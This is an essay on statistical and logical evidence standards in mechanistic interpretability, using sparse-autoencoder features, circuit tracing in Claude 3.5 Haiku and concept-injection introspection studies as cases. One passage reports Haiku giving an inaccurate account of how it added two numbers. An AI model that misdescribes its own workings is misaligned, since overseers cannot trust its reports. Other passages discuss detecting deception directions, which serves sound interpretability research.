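# Evidence Standards for Existence Proofs and Hypothesis Tests in Mechanistic Interpretability

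## What is being claimed, and what would show it

Mechanistic interpretability attempts to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. A network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets a large collection of numbers called weights, and each input then produces a second collection, called activations, on the way to an output. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the procedure that the weights carry out and almost never know what it is, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes. The paper divides the work of finding out into three steps: break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and check the guess. Most disputes about evidence concern the third step.

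### The objects of study

A *feature* is a direction or unit in a network's activations that researchers take to represent something in the input or output, such as the text being in Arabic script. If a feature is a direction φ, the projection of an input's activation vector h onto φ roughly measures how strongly the feature is present. Researchers moved from single neurons to directions because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a feature's activation match a concept and that the feature be causally relevant to it, so that turning the feature up or down changes the model's behaviour accordingly. The paper warns that many features found with current tools may fail the causal requirement.

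The usual tool for finding many features at once is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns h into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds h as b + Dz, where b is a constant and the columns of D are the candidate features. Training minimises the squared rebuilding error plus a penalty on how much of z is active. This objective doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful, so *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) treats the recovery of real structure as a separate question from good reconstruction. Reconstruction is also imperfect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test of a 16-million-feature dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the model running on rebuilt activations predicted text about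 as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A *circuit* is a subgraph of a network's components that a researcher claims carries out a particular task. The nodes are features or parts of the architecture, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The edges are the paths information takes between nodes. A standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. One attention head records at each position which word came just before. Another uses those records to find where the current word appeared earlier, and raises the probability of the word that followed it there.

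A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it.

Researchers test whether a network uses a component by intervening on it. *Ablation* removes or overwrites the component's activity to see what changes. *Activation patching* replaces activations in one run with activations from another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes it as taking three forward passes (runs from input to output). A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then on "The Colosseum is in", then on the Colosseum sentence again with one activation copied from the Eiffel run. If the answer moves towards Paris, that activation carries something that affects the answer. Such interventions test whether a component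 is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that they do so only on a specified distribution of inputs. Lamsiyah and colleagues also point out that ablating a feature the network uses may change nothing if the network has redundant pathways.

### Three kinds of claim

An *existence claim* is a claim that at least one case of something exists, such as "this model contains a feature that responds to Arabic script". It has the form "there is an x such that x has property F".

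A *comparative claim* is a claim that the average outcome differs between two conditions, such as with and without an intervention. For example, "Ablating this attention head makes the model worse at addition" compares the model's average performance with and without the head. The evidence this claim needs depends on which sums the average covers. If it covers only the forty sums the researcher tried, the claim can be checked directly against the results. Usually the researcher means sums in general, and then the forty are a sample.

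A *general claim* is about how common or typical something is across features, inputs, training runs or models. Its strongest form is "every x that is M is also F". Weaker forms replace "every" with "most" or a percentage. The field's best-known example of a general claim is the universality hypothesis, that models trained on similar tasks develop similar internal features and algorithms.

A claim about one model can easily turn into a claim about models in general, as when "GPT-2 has this circuit" becomes "language models do it this way" with no new experiment in between. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, borrows the terms *idiographic*, for research that describes an individual case, and *nomothetic*, for research that looks for regularities across cases. He thinks the field's aims are mostly nomothetic, while its experiments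 are necessarily done on particular models, each with its own architecture, starting weights and training data. A list of attention heads is a good idiographic result, but it can't be applied directly to another model because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Anyone making the general claim has to say what is supposed to recur: the function, the rough depth in the network, the moment in training when it appears, the connections to other parts, or the geometry.

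### What one instance can settle

Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, calls statements such as "there are black ravens" strictly existential and statements such as "all ravens are black" strictly universal, provided that they mention no particular individual, place or time. Negating a statement of either kind gives a statement of the other kind. For example, "not all ravens are black" means the same as "there is a raven which is not black". A law of nature is therefore equivalent to a prohibition, and Popper restates the conservation of energy as "there is no perpetual motion machine".

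Observing one white raven proves that white ravens exist and refutes the law that all ravens are black. Observing a thousand black ravens neither proves that law nor rules out white ravens, because the next raven could be white and nobody can search all of space and time. Popper called both kinds of statement "unilaterally decidable" because observation can verify but never falsify an existential statement, and can falsify but never verify a universal one. In interpretability, a single network with a real Arabic-script feature proves that networks can have such features and refutes the claim that none do. It does not show how common such features are, since every other network might lack one.

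All of this assumes that the instance is real, and establishing that takes most of the work. A feature that activates on ten hand-picked Arabic passages might be responding to any non-Latin script, or to right-to-left text. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate a label supported only by selected activating examples as weak evidence. They rate it higher if the label predicts activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative, and higher again if it holds up on near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. One case can be enough, but establishing it takes more than one observation and may take thousands of inputs.

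A failed search shows much less. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example that not seeing a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, writes that "language models cannot do this" amounts to "we failed to find" a prompt and a simulated character that can. Barez and colleagues agree that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, and they list verifying its absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods.

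Whether those methods can do that job depends on another of Popper's distinctions. "All human beings now living are under eight feet tall" has the form of a universal statement but covers a finite class that someone could in principle check one by one. Popper calls this *numerical universality* and treats such a statement as a conjunction of singular statements. "No attention head in this model copies the previous word on these thousand texts" is also numerically universal, and an afternoon of computing would check it. The same approach can't establish that "No direction in this model's activations represents deception", because there is a continuum of directions, and combinations of them, to try. Looking inside a network therefore makes some claims of absence checkable, but not all.

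Popper classed bare existence claims as non-empirical because nothing could refute them. He softened this with the case of hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. Attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties, so chemists knew what to look for. Claims about features in a network also become testable when they specify what to look for. No number of failed searches would refute "Somewhere in this network there is a feature for deception", but an experiment could refute "This direction in layer 12 is active when the model misstates what it knows, and removing it makes the misstatements rarer".

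General claims in interpretability are seldom so strict that one counterexample refutes them. The claim that most models of some kind have induction heads, for example, can still be true if one model lacks them. Claims about "most" need a sample and an estimate, and so do comparative claims that extend beyond the inputs the researcher tried.

### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose a researcher ablates one attention head in a model and records the probability the model assigns to the correct answer on ten prompts. The probability falls on nine prompts and rises on one.

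The *null hypothesis* is the account a test is meant to rule out, usually that there is no effect or no mechanism. Here, the null hypothesis would be that the ablation is as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Ten fair coins land nine or more the same way in 22 of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, so p is about 0.02. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which also depends on how plausible an effect was beforehand.

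*Effect size* is how large a difference or association is, not how strong the evidence is that it differs from zero. The coin-flip p-value would be 0.02 whether the nine drops were from 0.900 to 0.899 or from 0.9 to 0.1. A *confidence interval* gives a range of effect sizes compatible with the data. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated studies. Ten prompts give only an imprecise estimate of the underlying rate of drops. For nine drops out of ten, the standard exact 95% interval runs from about 55% to over 99%.

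*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If ablation lowers the probability on 80% of all prompts, a test at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 will detect the effect about 38% of the time with ten prompts and about 94% of the time with thirty. A non-significant result from a low-powered experiment is therefore very weak evidence that the effect is absent.

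Testing many components creates a *multiple comparisons* problem. The language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If none of them matters for a task and a researcher tests each at p < 0.05, using a test with a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, about seven will look significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00035. A test on ten prompts cannot reach that threshold, because even ten drops out of ten yield a p-value of 0.002.

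A p-value can be read in two ways. Ronald Fisher, writing in the 1920s, treated it as a graded measure, with smaller values counting more heavily against the null hypothesis. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, in the early 1930s, wanted a rule for making decisions. Under their rule, the researcher fixes a threshold in advance, rejects the null hypothesis if p falls below it and accepts it otherwise, which controls how often the procedure will err in the long run. With a threshold of 0.05, p-values of 0.04 and 0.0004 lead to the same decision, although on Fisher's reading the second is much stronger evidence against the null hypothesis.

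Scientists mostly set a fixed significance threshold but still treat smaller p-values as stronger evidence. They have a decent reason to do so. If the effect is real and the test has 80% power, about three quarters of the significant p-values should fall below 0.01. A paper whose significant p-values nearly all fall between 0.01 and 0.05 is therefore unusual, and it is natural to suspect selective reporting.

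### Where chance comes from

Statistical tests apply only when something in the experiment could have come out differently. In one respect, nothing could, because a forward pass with fixed weights and a fixed input produces the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. If ablating a head changes the output on one sentence, a p-value adds nothing to that finding.

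Under *greedy decoding*, a model always emits its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the text it writes can be repeatable. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that an intervention that never changes the most probable token leaves the text identical. The measured effect on the text is then exactly zero, but this doesn't show that the intervention did nothing, because the underlying probabilities may have changed. The opposite error is also possible, since one changed token in a control condition can produce a noticeable average effect that has nothing to do with the mechanism under study.

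Chance enters through the choices made around the calculation, most commonly the choice of inputs. The ten prompts represent a larger population, and another ten might have given seven drops instead of nine.

If a model samples its tokens at random, as chat systems commonly do, a researcher can draw a thousand answers to one prompt and learn a great deal about that prompt. Milička argues that these answers are not independent trials in the sense a wider claim needs, because they all come from the same distribution. He recommends varying the prompts and simulated characters as widely as possible. Even then, he argues, the result applies only to that model, with those settings and that way of choosing prompts.

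Training is also random, since the starting weights and often the order of the data depend on a random seed. A published model is therefore one of many that the same recipe could have produced. Trott looked at nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. These heads emerged at very similar times across seeds, usually around training step 1,000, after roughly two billion tokens, and somewhat earlier in larger models. Their position in the network varied much more. He measured only where the heads attend, which he says is necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do. Nine seeds are also too few to rule out frequent failures. If a recipe failed to produce a mechanism 28% of the time, all nine seeds would still show the mechanism about one time in twenty.

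The researcher's own search is the easiest source of error to overlook, and it affects existence claims as much as other claims. A researcher might search 16 million dictionary features for one that is on for ten Arabic passages and off for ten English ones. If each feature had an independent 50% chance of being on for each passage, it would have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching this pattern, and the search would find around fifteen features that matched by chance. Real features are mostly off, so the true number would differ, but chance matches are why a feature has to be tested on inputs that weren't used to find it. All fifteen chance matches would almost certainly fail on twenty new passages.

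Researchers search through interpretations as well as components. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a sceptical reader of a typical claim, such as "this head is an induction head", cannot tell a real mechanism from a story fitted to noise. It proposes fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that researchers must count a claim that misses its threshold as failed and cannot quietly restate it in a weaker form. A threshold fixed in advance can still be badly chosen.

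So the evidence needed depends on the kind of claim. A paper could cite the same forward passes for a claim that needs no significance test, a claim that depends on one, or a claim that no number of passes through a single model could establish.

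## Case studies offered as existence proofs

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found the Arabic-script feature in a tiny language model at Anthropic and described it in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Researchers have since moved on to far larger networks, but the paper is still a good illustration of how much checking a single instance takes.

The model had one layer, with an attention block and a block of 512 neurons. The team trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion samples of those neurons' activations and focused on one dictionary of 4,096 features. The Arabic-script feature is number 3450 in that dictionary.

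### One feature and five claims

For each feature they examined closely, the researchers tried to establish five claims:

1. When the feature is active, the context is usually present (specificity).
2. When the context is present, the feature is usually active (sensitivity).
3. The feature causes appropriate behaviour downstream.
4. The feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. Dictionary learning finds a similar feature in a different model.

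"Towards Monosemanticity" checks the feature's specificity with a *proxy* for Arabic script that does not depend on the feature. The proxy is a score that estimates how much likelier a string s is in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole: log(P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)). Arabic script is easy to identify because it has its own Unicode blocks. It makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about a 600-fold increase. This share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Most of the mistakes therefore occur at weak activations, which have little effect on the output because a feature's effect in a one-layer model is roughly proportional to its activation.

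The feature does less well on sensitivity. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-" ("the"), and a different Arabic-script feature was active on exactly those five. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the proxy was 0.74. This is enough to support the claim that the model has a feature that responds to Arabic script, but not that this feature is how the model represents Arabic script, because several features together represent it.

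A correlation with a proxy also depends on the quality of the proxy. The paper reports correlations for three other features, which are 0.8 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew script and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Bricken and colleagues attribute the base64 figure mostly to the proxy, which also picks up hexadecimal strings that another feature responds to. They may well be right, but counting a high correlation in favour of the feature and a low one against the proxy risks favouring the feature whatever the result. It is fairer to read the cases where the feature and the proxy disagree one by one. The researchers did this for a random set of examples with the DNA feature. In all but two of the disagreements, the feature had correctly indicated DNA, often written with spaces or punctuation that the proxy did not allow for.

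The third claim matters most for deciding whether the feature belongs to the model, because an autoencoder might pick up patterns in the text that the model never uses. The autoencoder isn't trained on the model's output, so the feature's effects on that output are an independent check. When the Arabic-script feature is active, it raises the probability of Arabic characters and of the fragments that the model assembles into them. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. When the researchers prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced text that matched their interpretation of the feature.

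The fourth claim is that the autoencoder had not simply reproduced an existing neuron. The researchers found only one neuron with any Arabic script among its 20 most activating examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron that most closely tracks the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

For the fifth claim, they trained a second model on the same data from a different random seed and found the feature in its dictionary that correlated best with the original, at 0.91. A search through a few thousand unrelated features would not produce a correlation that high by chance, because their correlations over 41 million tokens are very close to zero. The feature therefore doesn't depend on one particular set of starting weights, though two seeds give little evidence of how often it appears in general.

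### From the chosen feature to the typical one

Bricken and colleagues describe the four features in their case studies as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Most features respond to things for which nobody can write a simple proxy, such as text about fantasy games. The four case studies therefore don't show what the other features are like, which the researchers examined in a separate study.

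Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which was which. His scores reflected his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and whether it fitted both the activations and the effects on the output. Units often look coherent at their strongest activations but muddled at weaker ones, so the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and scored intervals separately. He rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

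This blinded rating is much better evidence about the typical feature than case studies like the Arabic one, although it comes from one rater with a stake in the result. The blinding may also have been imperfect, because sparse features and neurons can look different even without labels. The team excluded 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active, so the result covers only the remaining 89%. Features also did better than neurons in an automated check, in which Claude used written explanations to pick out which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The team also trained an autoencoder on a copy of the network with shuffled weights, and could make little sense of its features beyond those that respond to a single token.

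Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, later tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results for larger models, using open-source sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1. They could extract features and *steer* with them (turn a feature up or down to change the output). But the steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and they struggled to distinguish features with similar themes. They conclude that the method gives compelling demonstrations in selected cases but often falls short of the reliability that safety-critical uses would need. These results don't count against the Arabic-script feature, which belongs to another model, but they are a reason not to treat that feature as evidence that the method works in general.

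### Two-step reasoning and planned rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) moved from single features to chains of features, and from a one-layer model to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They call their case studies "existence proofs" that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They suspect similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but say they cannot guarantee it.

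The researchers start with a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features that are easier to interpret take the place of Haiku's neurons. For a single prompt, they draw a graph of which features influenced which others in producing the answer. Because each graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Haiku, they treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in Haiku itself.

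Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data. The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" towards "Austin", so the claim is that two-step reasoning occurs alongside the shortcut.

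The team then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the ones that make the model name a capital, and Haiku answered with the capitals of other states. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku answered with something other than a capital.

The swap is more convincing. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

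One correct swap is good but not overwhelming evidence of a Texas step. Without such a step, the intervention could still have made the model replace Austin with another state capital at random. This is plausible, since suppressing "Dallas" alone did something similar. Sacramento would then come up about one time in 49, or more often if the model favours the capitals of big states. The team made further swaps, some of them to places that are not US states, and those needed stronger injections. Two independent hits at one in 49 would happen by chance about once in 2,400 tries.

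Lindsey and colleagues warn that some of the agreement between their interventions and the graph is guaranteed, so it doesn't validate the graph. Each intervention holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so any direct effect before that layer must match the graph. After that layer, the graph's predictions can fail, because mechanisms it missed may outweigh the predicted effect or a chain of steps in it may not exist in Haiku. The team gives the most weight to changes in the model's output, which is another reason to care more about "Sacramento" than about a dip in the Texas features. They also chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, and tried to run validation experiments only after settling on a case.

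The poems show a different mechanism. The model, Haiku, wrote a couplet in which "grab it" rhymes with "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to find a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing these features and injecting another word changed the ending, but only when done at the line break.

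The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the other half, the replacement model may have no features for those words, or Haiku may not always plan. The figure therefore measures how often the method finds planning, and the true rate could be higher. Separately, they injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Because the sample was random, 70% is a fair estimate of how often this intervention works on such poems, but it does not measure how often Haiku plans without intervention.

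Across all their work, the researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published cases come from the successes and are "undoubtedly a biased sample".

### An ability that works one time in five

The Haiku study also found that the model described its own workings wrongly. After adding 36 and 59, it explained that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph instead showed parallel pathways, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. A model can therefore invent a plausible description of itself. Whether such reports ever depend on the internal state they describe remains an existence question.

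Lindsey (2026), also the lead author of the Haiku study, answers yes, with heavy qualifications, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first released in October 2025. He put a known state into the model and tested whether the model reported it. For each of 50 randomly chosen words, he recorded the model's activations on the request "Tell me about" that word and subtracted the average for other words, which left a vector that roughly represents the concept. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not have inferred the answer from its own text, and then named the concept correctly.

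Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. Lindsey also ran control trials without injection, and in 100 of these the production models never claimed to detect a thought.

The 20% success rate is strong evidence because of the controls. A model with a false-alarm rate of 3% would still produce no false alarms in 100 control trials about 5% of the time. But 20% of 50 words is ten successes, and at that rate, false alarms alone would produce ten or more only about twice in a million experiments. Lindsey chose the best layer and strength from a sweep, which makes a fluke more likely, but even a hundred combinations would raise the figure only to about two in ten thousand. Fisher's exact test, which compares two small sets of counts, would be the formal way to compare the trials with and without injection.

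So the injection changed the model's answers. Lindsey then tested some mundane explanations. If injection simply made the model say yes, it should also have produced more yeses to unrelated questions whose usual answer is no, but it didn't. If the model claimed detections only so that it could talk about the concept, it should have stopped when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept, but the detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials. Random vectors produced detections less often, in 9 of 100 trials, and only at a much greater strength.

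The ability is also fragile. In a companion experiment, the models had to repeat a written sentence and also name a word injected while they read it. Removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models much worse. Lindsey regards that result as an existence proof and makes no claim about its generality, so a failure rate of four in five does not refute it.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama gave none in 50. Thirty trials cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of 9%, because a model with that rate would still give no false alarms about 6% of the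 time. But 9% is far below Qwen's highest reporting rate of 53.9%.

Correct identifications of the injected concept never rose above 14% at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. The guesses leaned towards common, concrete, pleasant words regardless of the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They attribute the correct names to steering, since adding a concept to a model's activations tends to make the model talk about it. Lindsey had similarly argued that the detection needs explaining and the naming is unsurprising.

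Lederman and Mahowald's extra controls are a bigger problem for the replication. They asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, and at many layers it answered yes as often as it did about itself. At those layers, the yes answers seem to come from the style of the prompt. At layers where this bias was low, Qwen still answered that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials at one setting, and said yes in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen detected real injections at higher rates than these at the low-bias layers, so they still count the effect as real there.

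*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar mixture. Injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 percentage points on introspection questions and hardly at all on questions with obvious answers. It also shifted answers by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions, which have a clear answer that the model often gets wrong. In several conditions, this shift was larger than the one on introspection questions. Random noise of the same size as the concept vector had almost no effect. The paper acknowledges that injection might create a diffuse disturbance that happens to affect introspection questions most. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false positives across varied prompts, which partly addresses the concern about wording. Lindsey is a co-author, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

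Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object to the design of experiments that have only normal and injected trials. In such experiments, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is odd" are true on exactly the same trials, so even a perfect success rate can't show which of the two the model detects. They added a third condition, "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept but nobody alters its activations.

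Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when only the original two answers were available, but they also labelled many gaslight trials as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. A general sensitivity to oddness would explain all these results. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models in the same way. They conclude that success in the two-answer design cannot establish introspection, not that these open models lack it.

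I would put the disagreement in terms of what the successful trials are instances of.

There is good evidence that Opus 4.1 sometimes reports an injection because there was one. The evidence that it sometimes introspects is weaker, because "introspects" implies a particular way of arriving at the report. Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires an internal representation of the state as a state, and he says he did not demonstrate this directly.

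### When a demonstration suffices

Neel Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) treats existence proofs as a distinct kind of claim, "We found at least one example where X happens", and recommends matching a claim's confidence to the strength of its evidence. A single demonstration is strong enough evidence for an existence proof under four conditions.

First, the claim must not go beyond the case studied. "This one-layer model has a feature that responds to Arabic script" and "Haiku used a Texas step on this prompt" both meet this standard. "Haiku reasons in two steps" is broader than the evidence supports, unless it is read as "Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps".

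The instance must also be what its name implies, and the introspection study has trouble showing this. A demonstration must rule out the most similar alternatives. For an Arabic-script feature, these include features for other non-Latin scripts, and for introspection, they include a general mechanism for detecting unusual inputs. A demonstration can meet this requirement even if a different explanation, at another level of detail, would fit the same evidence.

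Third, the result has to be very improbable if the mechanism is absent. Call a result an accidental success if it passes the researcher's test without the mechanism, and let p be the probability of one in a single attempt. The attempt avoids an accidental success with probability 1 − p. If n attempts are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one accidental success is therefore

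1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is about 2% if p = 0.001 for each attempt and 64% if p = 0.05. A researcher who tries 20 things and shows only the one that worked therefore has a multiple comparisons problem.

| Chance of an accident in one attempt | 20 attempts | 4,096 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 2% | 98% |
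| 0.000001 | 0.002% | 0.4% |

The last column is the size of the dictionary that contains the Arabic-script feature. In a search that large, even a one-in-a-thousand coincidence is almost certain to occur somewhere, but coincidence does not plausibly explain this feature. If a feature were active on 100 tokens regardless of script, about 0.13 of them would be Arabic on average, and the chance of getting 81 would be negligible. Real attempts are seldom independent, because features overlap and prompts resemble each other. Even so, if each of n attempts has probability p of producing a coincidence, the chance of at least one is never more than n times p.

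The value of p depends on what "absent" means. A result of 81% Arabic would be extremely unlikely for a feature that fires at random, but it might be quite ordinary for a feature that detects right-to-left scripts if most right-to-left text in the data is Arabic. A tiny p against the wrong alternative proves very little, so this condition cannot replace the check on the feature's name.

The fourth condition is that the researcher discloses the search, since nobody can calculate the formula without n. This n includes the prompts, layers, strengths and features that the researcher tried and dropped. Lindsey and colleagues' "about a quarter of the prompts" is a rough disclosure. Lindsey is more exact about the first examples in the introspection paper, saying that he chose the prompts and injection strengths by hand but did not pick among the model's responses.

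### Choosing the best example

Scientists usually object to cherry-picking, but it makes sense when the claim is only that something exists. Anyone who wants to show that white ravens exist should present the whitest one they have. However, the candidate that looks best in a search is also the one most likely to have benefited from luck.

Retesting on fresh data reduces the risk of accepting a candidate that passed by luck. In the earlier example of 20 attempts tested at p = 0.05, if the mechanism is absent from all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The researcher then retests the best candidate on data that played no part in choosing it. Because only one candidate is tested this time, the chance of another accidental pass is 5%, and the overall chance of being fooled falls to about 3%. A third test on fresh data lowers it to about 0.2%, at which point it no longer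 matters how the researcher found the candidate.

The new data must be able to expose the mistake. If every Arabic passage in the first sample came from news sites, a feature for news might pass as a feature for Arabic, and it would pass again on a thousand new passages from the same sites. Singh and colleagues' gaslight trials meet this requirement because they separate injection from oddness, which had always occurred together in the original experiment. More trials of the original kind would only have made the estimate of the success rate more precise.

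Case studies selected for being interpretable cannot establish how common interpretable features are. Suppose that 5 of the 20 features in a dictionary are interpretable, a rate of 25%, and a researcher publishes the best 3. Further tests will confirm that all 3 are interpretable, but they will not correct an estimate of the rate that is biased by how the features were selected. To estimate the rate, the researcher has to draw features at random from a stated population and report the failures along with the successes.

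Selecting a setting biases a result in the same way as selecting an example. Opus 4.1's 20% is its rate at the best layer and strength. If the same trials were used to choose that setting and to measure the rate, the figure is probably a little high even for that setting. New trials there would correct this, but they still wouldn't give the rate at a typical layer. In Lederman and Mahowald's results for Qwen, the detection rate ranges from 3.6% at the worst layer to 53.9% at the best.

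## Small experiments that compare two conditions

A researcher suspects that a certain feature makes a language model refuse requests. She collects twenty harmless requests and steers the model with the feature on ten of them, chosen at random. The model refuses 8 of the 10 requests with steering and 2 of the other 10 without it.

With only twenty requests, even a gap this large could be due to chance. Some harmless requests sound dangerous, and if most of those happened to be in the steered group, the model would have refused more often there even if the feature had no effect on refusals. A significance test estimates how often chance assignment alone would produce a gap at least this large.

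### Fisher's exact test

The usual test for a table of small counts is Fisher's exact test. Ronald Fisher reportedly devised it after a colleague, Muriel Bristol, claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into her cup first.

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not steered | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The null hypothesis is that steering makes no difference. In that case, the model would have refused the same ten requests in either condition, and the number of them in the steered group depends only on the random assignment. The p-value is the fraction of possible assignments that would produce a difference between the groups at least as large as the one observed.

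1. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten requests out of twenty, all equally likely.
2. To get exactly eight refusals in the steered group, the draw must include 8 of the 10 refused requests (45 ways) and 2 of the 10 answered ones (45 ways). That makes 45 × 45 = 2,025 assignments.
3. More extreme results count too. Nine refusals can happen in 10 × 10 = 100 ways and ten refusals in one way, which brings the total to 2,126, or 1.15% of all assignments.
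4. A two-sided test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction. The table is symmetrical, so this doubles the figure, and p is about 0.023.

In general, if N requests include K refusals and n of the requests are steered, the probability that exactly k refusals fall in the steered group is

C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

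Now suppose the model had refused 3 of the 10 steered requests and none of the other 10. Three refusals can fall among twenty requests in 1,140 ways. All three are in the steered group in 120 of these and in the other group in another 120, so p = 240/1,140, or about 0.21. If steering had no effect on refusals, all three would still fall in the same group more than one time in five.

Fisher's test is conservative. It holds the total number of refusals fixed. This suits a tea tasting where the taster knows how many cups had milk first, but a researcher who steers ten requests out of twenty doesn't know in advance how many refusals she will get. With counts this small, the p-value can also take only a few values, and the largest one below 0.05 may be well below it. If the model refused half of all requests in both conditions, comparing ten requests with ten would give p < 0.05 in only about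 1.3% of experiments, not 5%. Boschloo's test, a 1970 refinement of Fisher's, is more powerful for the same data.

Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, which makes real effects easier to miss. If steering truly raised the refusal rate from 20% to 80%, an experiment with ten requests per condition would give p < 0.05 only about 64% of the time.

### The smallest p-value a sample allows

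With three cases in each condition, there are only 20 ways to divide the six cases between the two conditions. Even if the behaviour appears in every case with the intervention and in none without it, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

| Cases in each condition | Possible splits | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

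A researcher who compares two groups of three with this test cannot get a significant result, whatever she finds. A one-sided test would halve these figures, but it is fair only if she chose a direction before seeing the data.

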